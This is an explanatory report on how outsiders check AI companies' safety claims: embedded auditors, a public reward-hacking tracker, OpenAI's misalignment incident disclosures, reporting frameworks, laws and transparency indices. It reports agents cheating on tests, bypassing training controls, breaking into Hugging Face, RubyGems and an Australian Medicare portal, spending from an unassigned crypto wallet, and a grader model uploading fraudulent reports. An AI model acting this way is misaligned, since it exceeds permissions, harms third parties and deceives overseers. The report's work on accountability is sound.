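In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff, including company computers, office space and internal tools. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand. METR can state publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

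| Checker | Who chooses and pays | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and NIST | Governments | Mainly the models | The institute |
| METR, inside Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR, whose donors fund it | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | METR, apart from agreed redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic chose it | Narrow, for one chapter of a report | Anthropic must approve |
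| ISO certification body | The company chooses and pays | Documents, staff and sampled records | The company usually publishes only the certificate |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says a good evaluator needs expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. METR does well on independence. According to Tom's Hardware France's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, it takes no money from AI companies and relies on individuals, foundations and public bodies such as AISI for funding.

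Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also working with Anthropic on evaluations, but its position is different. The same article reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards. Faculty may do excellent work, but a partner with that much at stake has a reason to avoid conflict with Anthropic, and readers of Faculty's findings should know about the deal.

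Anthropic compares METR's role with that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is useful but too generous, because a bank can't choose its regulator or ask it to leave. Anthropic invited METR, and an invited evaluator may soften its criticism to keep its access, even if no company pays its salaries. Anthropic could reduce this worry by publishing how long the arrangement lasts and who can end it.

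#### Proposals for wider audits

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and more editorial independence than it had in earlier evaluations. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. In October, it proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose the limits on access. In a private interview, an engineer might mention something missing from the written records, such as that the team holds the review meeting after the launch.

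Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI have signed an agreement with the White House to carry out independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI has promised a scheme similar to Anthropic's but had not presented a plan by mid-October. Critics of private auditors compare them to accounting firms, which have faced conflicts of interest with the businesses they audit, and think only government regulation will do. They are right that voluntary schemes let the company choose who checks it, but until laws requiring audits take effect, a company that doesn't agree to a voluntary review will often not be reviewed at all.

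### What an outside test can show

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that puts many companies' models through the same tests. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these results across 25 scenarios:

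| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A gap this wide is strong evidence that the models behave differently in these scenarios. The small gap between the leading models calls for more caution. With one run for each of the 25 scenarios, the lowest possible rate above zero would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% must come from repeated runs of the same scenarios. A different set of 25 scenarios might change the order of the leading models.

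The rates also don't show how often these agents cheat in ordinary work, because the scenarios may offer more or fewer opportunities than a real job. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. That aim is sensible, but it is hard to tell from these results whether a model that cheats on small tasks will do something worse when more is at stake.

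Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests and controls the findings, so the companies it ranks did not commission the ranking. But it has ties to some of them. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's model came first. Gray Swan also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, though one of Nvidia's models did worst in the prompt injection test, where attacks on it succeeded in 94.3% of cases. Both ties are reasons to want another group to repeat the tests, although neither shows that the results are wrong.

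A company can still choose which outside results to quote. Google could truthfully tell customers that two of its Gemini 4 models resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. Google's own 2026 report left out numbers of this kind. But a customer who saw only these results would not learn that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most runs.

Gray Swan's results also can't show whether a company kept a promise about its conduct. OpenAI's low cheating rate is evidence about one released model, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI monitors its unreleased models or tells people promptly when one of them causes damage.

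### What incidents can show

For those questions, OpenAI's own list of incidents is better evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls during training and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it weeks later. On 16 September, OpenAI published six more cases alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its procedure for deciding what to disclose. By 16 October, the list had grown to 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

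The list is unusually candid. In one case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, questioned whether it had permission, and spent money from it anyway. In another, a model that OpenAI uses as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation. The second case is relevant to many published safety scores because they also depend on automated graders.

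OpenAI warned that the list is neither complete nor a measure of how often its agents misbehave, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Dividing the 19 cases by the billions of test and training runs that OpenAI searched would give a meaningless rate, since OpenAI publishes only selected cases and can't publish those it failed to find.

Outsiders can find some of what a company leaves out. OpenAI officials knew that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring but decided not to disclose it, and the public learned of it from Reuters. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages, only after others had reported it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, including 25 in which the agent both exceeded its instructions and engaged in some form of deception. The list is a useful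 cross-check, though it also covers other developers and can't include incidents that nobody caught or reported.

OpenAI's low cheating rate and its long list of incidents are compatible. Gray Swan tested a released model in December, while most of OpenAI's cases involved earlier models, often unreleased ones still in training or testing.

#### The Australian Medicare breach

The best-documented case is the breach of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending when it got past the portal's restrictions and accessed non-public files. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which used emails and texts that the government released to parliament.

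| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness exists | 88 |

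OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. These delays are more informative than the number of incidents because they show whether monitoring and notification work. Any company that runs agents could publish both delays for every serious incident. The government's own systems failed to detect the breach, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after OpenAI's email.

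OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). When the government announced the breach, it had found no wider compromise of the network but was still investigating. A finding of no evidence is weaker when it comes from the company responsible than when it comes from investigators who have examined the server.

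The breach also exposes a gap in the disclosure procedure. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little investigation within 12, but set no fixed timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Cases that affect outsiders go on this "slow track". The Medicare breach wasn't among the reports of 16 September, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* observed, although OpenAI had known about it for at least a month. The slow track probably explains why. OpenAI could therefore meet every published deadline while its most serious cases remained unpublished.

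OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and says it now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation traffic for misalignment. An auditor with internal access could check the claim of full coverage by picking runs at random and looking for the monitor's record of each.

Other companies can write their rules before they have an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on a literature review to set out seven design choices for a reporting system, including who sends and receives reports, whether near misses count, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. In OpenAI's scheme, any employee can flag a case, but OpenAI's teams decide whether to make it public. A smaller company could let someone outside the product team make that decision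 and publish the number of cases it kept private.

### When disclosure could help attackers

Companies object that attackers can use detailed evidence of failure to find weaknesses, and for some details they are plainly right. The Medicare agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and publishing the method before the agency fixed the weakness would have helped others exploit it. That risk was a reason to delay telling the public, but not to delay telling Services Australia.

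Companies may keep information secret for commercial reasons as well as for security. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though Anthropic became more open as talks went on. Anthropic's reasons for withholding information include the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. A company should state which reason applies to each omission, since readers may accept one and doubt the other.

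**Redaction** lets a company publish most of a document and black out the rest. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in its public Risk Reports and aims to justify each one briefly. Readers then know that something is missing but can't tell whether it would have changed their conclusions.

**Confidential access** lets a reviewer read the missing parts and judge whether they matter, but only where the company grants access. METR, for example, can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models. A person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that information companies treat as valuable intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

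**Summary findings** give the public the reviewer's conclusion without the dangerous detail. Readers have to trust the reviewer's judgement, so the summary should state what the reviewer saw, what the company withheld and where the reviewer and the company disagreed.

The chatbot company could use all three for its test of the content setting, which failed in 12 of 300 conversations. It could publish the failure rate and the general types of failure, withhold the exact wording that got past the setting, and show all 12 conversations to an outside child-safety specialist. The specialist might then publish the statement, "I read all 12 failed conversations and agree with the company's description of ten. I consider the other two more serious than the company does."

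## Publishing in a form that others can compare

An outside reviewer can confirm the chatbot company's figures, but a parent choosing between two apps also needs to compare one company's figures with the other's. Suppose the company reports that its strict content setting held in 96% of test conversations, and a competitor reports 99%. The competitor may have used easier conversations, or counted only the most explicit replies as failures. The app with the higher score could be less safe, and the parent can't tell unless both companies explain how they got their figures.

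### What a comparable report contains

| Item | What the chatbot company could print | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Consumer app and website, in English and Spanish. Excludes the version we sell to businesses" | Applying the result to every product |
| Period | "We ran the tests from 1 to 14 June 2027, on the version released on 20 June" | Assuming that the figure describes a later version |
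| Definitions | "A failure is any reply that describes a sexual act or flirts with the user" | Treating two companies' failures as the same thing |
| Denominators | "12 failures in 300 conversations" | Reading a low count as a low rate |
| Method | "Child-safety specialists wrote the conversations. Software graded them, and two people checked a sample" | Mistaking a lenient grader for a safe product |
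| Changes since the last report | "We added role-play this year. On last year's conversations alone, the setting failed 3% of the time" | Mistaking a harder test for a weaker safeguard |
| Known gaps | "We have not tested voice mode" | Assuming that an unmentioned feature is safe |

These items fit on half a page. They let readers see when figures such as 96% and 99% aren't comparable, but making them comparable requires both companies to run the same test. The chatbot company could make that possible by publishing 100 of its conversations with the grading rules and keeping the other 200 hidden from its own engineers. It could also publish its figures as a spreadsheet with the same row names every year, so that anyone comparing 20 companies wouldn't have to copy numbers out of 20 differently designed reports.

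### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD runs a common questionnaire for AI companies on behalf of the G7, a group of seven large economies. The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process at its 2023 summit, and that process produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The OECD launched the questionnaire in February 2025 so that organisations could explain publicly how they follow the code.

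The first version had 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing risks and security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling AI-made content, safety research, and benefits to society. By 30 November 2026, the OECD had listed 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They come from large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as from RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and a preparatory school in Korea.

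The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* calls for a new report at least every 12 months. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon, had gone more than a year without another report under the same name. At the launch of the new version, the OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it, but only about 20 of them had a 2026 report by the end of November. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those without one.

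The OECD checks that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but not whether the answers are true. It can remove an organisation from its page of participants for giving inaccurate information, but someone else would usually have to find the inaccuracy.

#### Google's answers

Google's report from April 2025 is 28 pages long, compared with 10 for Anthropic's and 60 for Microsoft's. Most of the answers describe policies, teams and tools in a few paragraphs and link to other documents. When asked how often it reviews its security measures, Google replied that its teams review security plans, watch for suspicious activity and carry out "routine security evaluations and audits", but it did not say how often. When asked whether it uses metrics to evaluate risk, and with what caveats, Google said it uses benchmarks for safety, privacy and security,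 but it gave no results or caveats.

The report contains some numbers, such as the $10 million that started a research fund and the 24,000 prompts in a benchmark that Google helped develop. None of them measures how well any of Google's safeguards works. Google refers readers to its model cards and technical reports for test results.

Even the reporting period is unclear. One published copy of Google's report lists it as the second quarter of 2025, and another lists it as "2025" (Google, 2025). Both copies date from April, so the period is probably when Google submitted the report, not the time its answers cover.

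#### How far answers in prose can be compared

With some work, readers can use prose answers to compare whether companies have a given practice, by writing a criterion and looking for a sentence that meets it. Researchers did this with a separate set of answers from Google for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what AI developers disclose. Asked how it acquires its training data, Google replied that it uses "most of these industry methods" and described the kinds of data it had collected. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* scores the answer zero because it doesn't identify the methods, though a reader skimming the answer could easily have counted it as disclosure.

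Prose is much less useful for comparing how widely a company applies a practice or how well it works. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) studied the first 24 reports. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned or were trying out, and few gave error rates or benchmark results. Two companies might both describe a red-teaming programme when one tests every product and the other has only run a pilot.

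Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questionnaire, because many of its questions asked only whether an organisation did something. They also found that some companies gave links instead of answers. A linked page can change or disappear, which makes it hard to tell what the company claimed when it submitted the report.

The first round of reports made it easier to find several companies' statements on one subject, but readers could rarely tell which company did more. When it launched the new version, the OECD (2026) said that participants provide "comparable information on their AI practices", which is too generous a description of the first round.

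Companies have mixed motives for making their reports comparable. As Bogen and colleagues point out, a company with good practices gains little from reporting them if nobody can see that they are better than a competitor's, but closer comparison may also expose the company's gaps.

#### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, launched on 28 May 2026, has 31 numbered questions, most of which combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. Organisations first state whether they develop models, build applications or use AI systems made by others, and each question indicates which of these groups should answer it. This should help organisations such as the Canadian company TELUS Digital, which marked several sections of the first version "not applicable" because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems.

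Several new questions concern AI agents. One is about which controls a company applies, such as limits on the tools an agent can use, human approval for sensitive actions, or logs of what the agent did. The choices include "Not currently implemented", so a company can easily admit a gap. Another question is about who can decide to release a system and what evidence that person needs.

Readers can use the tick boxes to count, for instance, how many model developers use outside red teams. But a company can tick that box whether outsiders test one product or all of them. The form also has a field for the metrics a company uses but doesn't require their values. The chatbot company could provide these details by writing "Outsiders tested 14 of our 20 features before release" in the text box and adding the results.

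### A model card that came late

In its April 2025 report, Google told the OECD that it publishes model cards and technical reports "regularly", but it had just been late with an important model card. A model card is a short document on a model's uses, limits and test results.

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without a model card. Within a week, anyone could use the model for free. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a report on each significant new model. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reported Google's explanation that the release was experimental and that the card would come when the model was generally available. Google published a card on 16 April, which critics said had too little detail on safety, and a fuller version at the end of the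 month.

| Starting point | Date | When the first card appeared |
|---|---|---|
| First public access | 25 March 2025 | 22 days later |
| General availability | 17 June 2025 | 62 days earlier |

Google could therefore describe the same card as two months early. The White House promise had no deadline, so it left unclear which date counted. For users, the relevant date is when they could first use the model, because the risks begin then.

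Anyone can turn this kind of promise into an indicator by recording the dates when each model first becomes available to the public and when its model card appears. The record should also show whether the card meets a short list of requirements, such as safety results with a stated method, because a company could otherwise meet its deadline with an almost empty document. Over ten releases, the median and longest delays would show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. Outsiders can do this without the company's help if someone saves a dated copy of each card.

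### What the law requires

Several laws now require companies to publish some of what they used to publish voluntarily. The American laws in the table apply to frontier developers, which make the most advanced models. California defines these models by the amount of computation used to train them.

| Rules | Dates | Who they cover | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A public safety framework from the larger developers, and a public report with each new model. Critical safety incidents go to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
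| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A public safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to those in California and New York, plus an independent audit every year |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 | Companies that supply these models in the EU, with extra duties for the riskiest, which normally means more than 10^25 operations | A public summary of training data, and technical documents for regulators and business customers |
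| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025 | Companies that choose to sign | A way to show compliance with the Act. First reports on serious incidents are due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation of its RAISE Act, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) notes that the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, have approved the code of practice as meeting the requirements of the EU AI Act. A company that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

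California's law would have helped with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it requires a company to publish its report on a new model no later than the day it deploys the model. But giving outsiders a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment under the law. A company might argue that an "experimental" release falls under that exception, although the argument would be weak once millions of people were using the model for everyday tasks.

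#### What the law leaves voluntary

These laws require documents, deadlines and in some cases audits, but none requires companies to publish the same safety metric from the same test. In California, a large developer writes and publishes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise the developer for breaking it. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

The American laws also concentrate on extreme harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. None of the three state laws would make the chatbot company publish how often its teenage content setting fails. California's incident reporting rules are similarly limited. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach at least 29 days after its security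 team had documented it, well over California's 15-day deadline. But the breach probably wouldn't have counted as a critical safety incident, since nobody was injured and there was no sign of a greater risk of catastrophe.

Much of the required information goes to governments, not the public. For instance, large developers in California send the state government summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* argues that detailed reports like these may be among the few ways to catch such risks early, because outsiders see little of what happens inside a company. Keeping some of this material confidential makes sense, but customers can't compare developers using reports they can't see. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* more broadly criticises new laws and voluntary commitments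 for increasingly favouring disclosure "behind closed doors".

A legal duty to publish doesn't guarantee publication either. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, looked for the training-data summaries that the EU requires. By March 2026, they had found none from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. They graded five summaries from other developers, and only Microsoft's, for a Phi model, failed. Swiss AI, a research project, got top marks for its Apertus model, so cost is a poor excuse for the largest companies. The European Commission could not yet issue fines in March, which may help explain the delay.

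Legal duties probably still affect what companies choose to measure and publish. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found through interviews that developers often give social-impact disclosures low priority unless they help sell a product or satisfy a regulator. Outsiders can test a released model for bias, but only the developer can give an authoritative account of its data sources or training infrastructure, so a legal requirement would add most on those subjects.

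### Outside comparisons

#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index comes from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, who have scored major developers on 100 indicators since 2023. The indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and its use after release. A company earns points for disclosing information, whether or not it is flattering.

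*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition, from December 2025, scored 13 companies. It gives IBM the highest score, 95, and xAI and Midjourney the lowest, 14 each. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the fall as a decline in openness, but the researchers also added indicators and made several existing ones stricter, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. They scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, too.

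A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of the second effect. All 13 companies average 40, but without xAI and Midjourney the other 11 average about 45, so those two newcomers account for roughly five of the 18 points lost. To find out how much of the rest came from stricter indicators, researchers would have to score the companies' 2024 documents against the 2025 indicators.

Some of the decline is probably real. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* found separately that companies' own reporting on environmental impact and bias had become sparser over time, though these topics are only part of what the index covers.

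The scores behind the average also vary widely. The 12 companies other than IBM average about 35. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index finished in the middle, whereas the forum's members had done much better than other companies in the study of the White House commitments. The two results are compatible because the commitments emphasised safety practices that suited frontier developers, while companies also earn points in the index for disclosing information about data and computing power, which those developers tend to withhold.

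Companies that signed the EU code of practice scored above average. The code may have made them more open, but companies that were already open may also have been more willing to sign.

#### Partnership on AI's review

For its 2026 review, Partnership on AI also looked at 13 organisations, using more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It considered only what they publish about the effects of their models after release, under four practices:

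- sharing information on how people use the models
- sharing research on effects on society, and helping others to do it
- reporting incidents and violations of the company's policies
- sharing feedback from users

The review rates progress in words, with separate ratings for the leaders in each practice and the rest of the field. Leaders made "significant" progress on usage information and "moderate" progress on the other three practices. The rest of the field made "limited" progress on incidents and violations. The summary rates their progress on usage information as "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another, so that rating is unreliable.

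Partnership on AI concludes that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harm or serious incidents are. Companies publish figures on child sexual abuse material, for example, but not on how often people misuse models in other ways. They also measure environmental effects differently, so the figures they do publish can't be compared.

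Partnership on AI works with some of the companies it assesses, and has launched guidance on responsible AI with one of them, Google. A review by an organisation without such ties would be a useful check, though the ties don't make Partnership on AI's findings wrong, and some of those findings are critical.

#### Surveys of a wider group of companies

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO run the AI Company Data Initiative. It uses questions based on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI to collect information on how companies in many industries govern AI. Many of these companies use AI without developing their own models, so questions about staff training or who is responsible for AI decisions suit them better than questions about training data.

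The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that assesses large companies' effects on society, covers 200 technology companies. In its 2025 work on ethical AI, the Alliance examines whether these companies have published principles and what they disclose about putting those principles into practice. Its criteria are less demanding than most of the transparency index's indicators, but it covers hardware makers and telephone companies that the index leaves out.

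#### Why the results differ

| Comparison | Companies | What it assesses | What a good result doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 13 model developers | Disclosure on 100 specific points | That the disclosed practices are safe |
| Partnership on AI's review | 13 model providers | Progress on four kinds of public information | That harm is rare |
| AI Company Data Initiative | Companies in many industries | Policies and governance for AI | That staff follow the policies |
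| World Benchmarking Alliance | 200 technology companies | Principles and their implementation | That products work as the principles require |

A company could have clear principles and a named person responsible for AI but tell the public almost nothing about its training data. It would do well in the last two comparisons and poorly in the first.

The index and Partnership on AI's review seem to disagree more directly. According to Exame, the index's researchers found that companies were disclosing less about the use and impact of their models, while Partnership on AI found more public information on use than ever. The most likely explanation is that a few leading companies publish detailed studies, which add a lot to public knowledge but barely raise an average across 13 companies. The index had also added stricter questions on this subject, and the review came out five months after the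 index.

A customer should look up the individual indicators that matter for the purchase, because a total score may depend mostly on irrelevant subjects. For example, a school choosing a chatbot needs to know about tests on teenage accounts, and even a total score as high as IBM's 95 wouldn't show that.

### The Progress Hub

Partnership on AI is building a permanent place for some of this information, the Global AI Progress Hub, which it announced on 6 July 2026 during a United Nations meeting on AI governance. Organisations will record their work on responsible AI, what progress they have made and what effect it has had. The hub will also track actions that follow from international summits. The public will have access from spring 2027.

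The aim is "a verified, shared baseline" of good practice, but Partnership on AI didn't explain in its announcement who will verify the entries or how. The early contributors it names are BBC StoryWorks and a programme at New America, a research institute, and neither is a large AI developer.

When the hub opens, readers can check whether it keeps old versions of each entry, gives the total beside each count and shows which organisations declined to answer. If it does, someone could look up the chatbot company in 2028 and see that it had tested 14 of its 20 features the year before, which six it had not tested, and whether it had tested them since.

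## A worked example: one company's indicators over a year

Oakmere and all its figures are invented. The company sells an AI agent that handles customer service for online shops and can pay refunds. On its website, it promises to "build safety in from the start". In April, once they have one quarter's figures to use as baselines, its managers publish five indicators so that shop owners can check at the end of the year whether the company has kept this promise.

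| Indicator | Definition | Denominator | Baseline | Target | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early hazard reviews | The team finishes a written hazard review before the design freeze, the day it stops changing the plan | All launches in the quarter, with no exemptions | 6 of 20 | 90% in the fourth quarter | Head of product | Dated reviews and freeze dates |
| Harmful actions in testing | The agent pays the wrong sum or person, or promises a refund that the shop's policy forbids | 400 test conversations | 12 of 400 | 1% or less in the fourth quarter | Head of engineering | Full test records and grading rules |
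| Incidents | Confirmed cases of the same harmful actions with real customers | All conversations in the quarter | 9 in 300,000 | At most 2 per 100,000 in the fourth quarter | Head of customer service | A file on each case |
| Approval of large refunds | The payment system blocks every refund over $200 until a person approves it | None, because the answer is yes or no | No | Yes by 30 June | Head of payments | A trial refund that the system blocks |
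| Outside test | An outside tester judges that the agent failed | 300 conversations that the tester writes | None | None in the first year | Chief executive | The tester's own report |

A hazard review needs specific hazards, and published tests of agents are a good source of them. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes agents that learn the wrong lesson from past cases. For example, an agent that remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels may start giving them to customers who signed for the delivery. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes one task with two customer accounts that look alike and another in which a large refund needs an approval that doesn't exist.

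NIST (2026) found little guidance on reporting AI incidents, and existing databases each use their own criteria, so Oakmere has to write its own definition of an incident. It decides to count false promises even if no money changes hands. Air Canada's chatbot made such a promise when it told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight, although the airline had no such policy. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

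The approval step follows OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, which lists large refunds among the actions that a person should oversee until the agent has proved reliable. Oakmere chose the $200 threshold itself. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) also uses $200, as a cap on what its simulated agents can give as goodwill in one case, to approximate what front-line staff can offer.

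### The results

| Indicator | First quarter | Fourth quarter | Change | Against the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early hazard reviews | 6 ÷ 20 = 30% | 17 ÷ 22 = 77% | Up 47 percentage points | Missed |
| Harmful actions in testing | 12 ÷ 400 = 3% | 5 ÷ 400 = 1.25% | Down 1.75 percentage points, or 58% | Missed by one failure |
| Incidents per 100,000 conversations | 9 ÷ 3 = 3 | 18 ÷ 12 = 1.5 | Rate down 50%, count up 100% | Met |
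| Approval of large refunds | No | Yes, since 31 August | In place | Met 62 days late |
| Outside test | None | 18 ÷ 300 = 6% | No earlier figure | No target |

#### Hazard reviews

The rise in early reviews is the clearest improvement of the year. The number of launches without an early review fell from 14 to five, and Oakmere allowed no exemptions, so it couldn't raise the percentage by reclassifying launches. It still missed its target, which would have required early reviews for 20 of the 22 launches.

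The reviews may also have become shallower. The median time spent on each fell from three hours to one, according to Oakmere's log. Staff may have become quicker with practice, or hurried to finish before the freeze. In the fourth quarter, six of the 17 reviews led to a design change, so at least some were useful. A team could also improve its score by delaying the design freeze, so the evidence includes the freeze dates.

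Of the five launches without an early review, four were changes to the wording of messages, but one let the agent pay refunds to a card other than the one the customer had used. That launch probably carried more risk than most of the 17 that Oakmere reviewed.

#### Failures in testing

The fall from 12 failures to five is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the agent's true failure rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 9% of the time (two-sided p-value about 0.09). The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about four percentage points to a slight rise.

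The p-value of 0.09 comes from a common approximation that is unreliable when counts are small. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend other methods for small tests. Fisher's exact test, which they consider too cautious, gives about 0.14 for Oakmere's figures. Their preferred Bayesian method gives about a 95% probability that the failure rate fell at all, if Oakmere starts with no view of either rate. The evidence favours an improvement but isn't strong. With one fewer failure in the fourth quarter, the approximate p-value would have been 0.04, and Oakmere could have called the result "significant" even though the evidence would still have been modest.

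Many evaluators skip this step. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) re-examined a public ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

All these calculations assume that the 400 conversations are independent. Oakmere actually ran 80 scenarios five times each, so the real uncertainty is wider.

Oakmere replaced 30 of the 80 test scenarios during the year because shops had changed their refund policies. If the new scenarios were easier, that could also explain part of the fall.

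| Scenarios | First quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 that stayed the same | 7 failures in 250 (2.8%) | 4 failures in 250 (1.6%) |
| The 30 that Oakmere replaced | 5 failures in 150 (3.3%) | 1 failure in 150 (0.7%) |

Total failures fell by seven, and the part of the test that changed accounted for four of those seven. Oakmere can check whether the new scenarios are easier by running the 30 old ones on the current agent with the old shop policies loaded.

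Oakmere also needs to be clear about what the 1.25% describes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a system's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider range of similar questions. Shop owners care about performance on the wider range, and an estimate of that from 80 scenarios is more uncertain than an estimate of performance on the 80 scenarios themselves.

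#### The outside tester's result

The outside tester examined the same version of the agent in the same quarter and found failures in 18 of 300 conversations, or 6%. That is almost five times Oakmere's rate, and a gap this size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Most of the gap comes from the definition of a failure. In ten of the 18 cases, the agent paid the right refund to the right customer but didn't check whether the customer was eligible. Oakmere's grading software reads only the conversation and the final payment, so it can't detect a skipped check. Without those ten cases, the tester's rate would be 8 in 300, or 2.7%. The remaining gap between 2.7% and 1.25% could easily be chance, or the tester's scenarios may have been harder.

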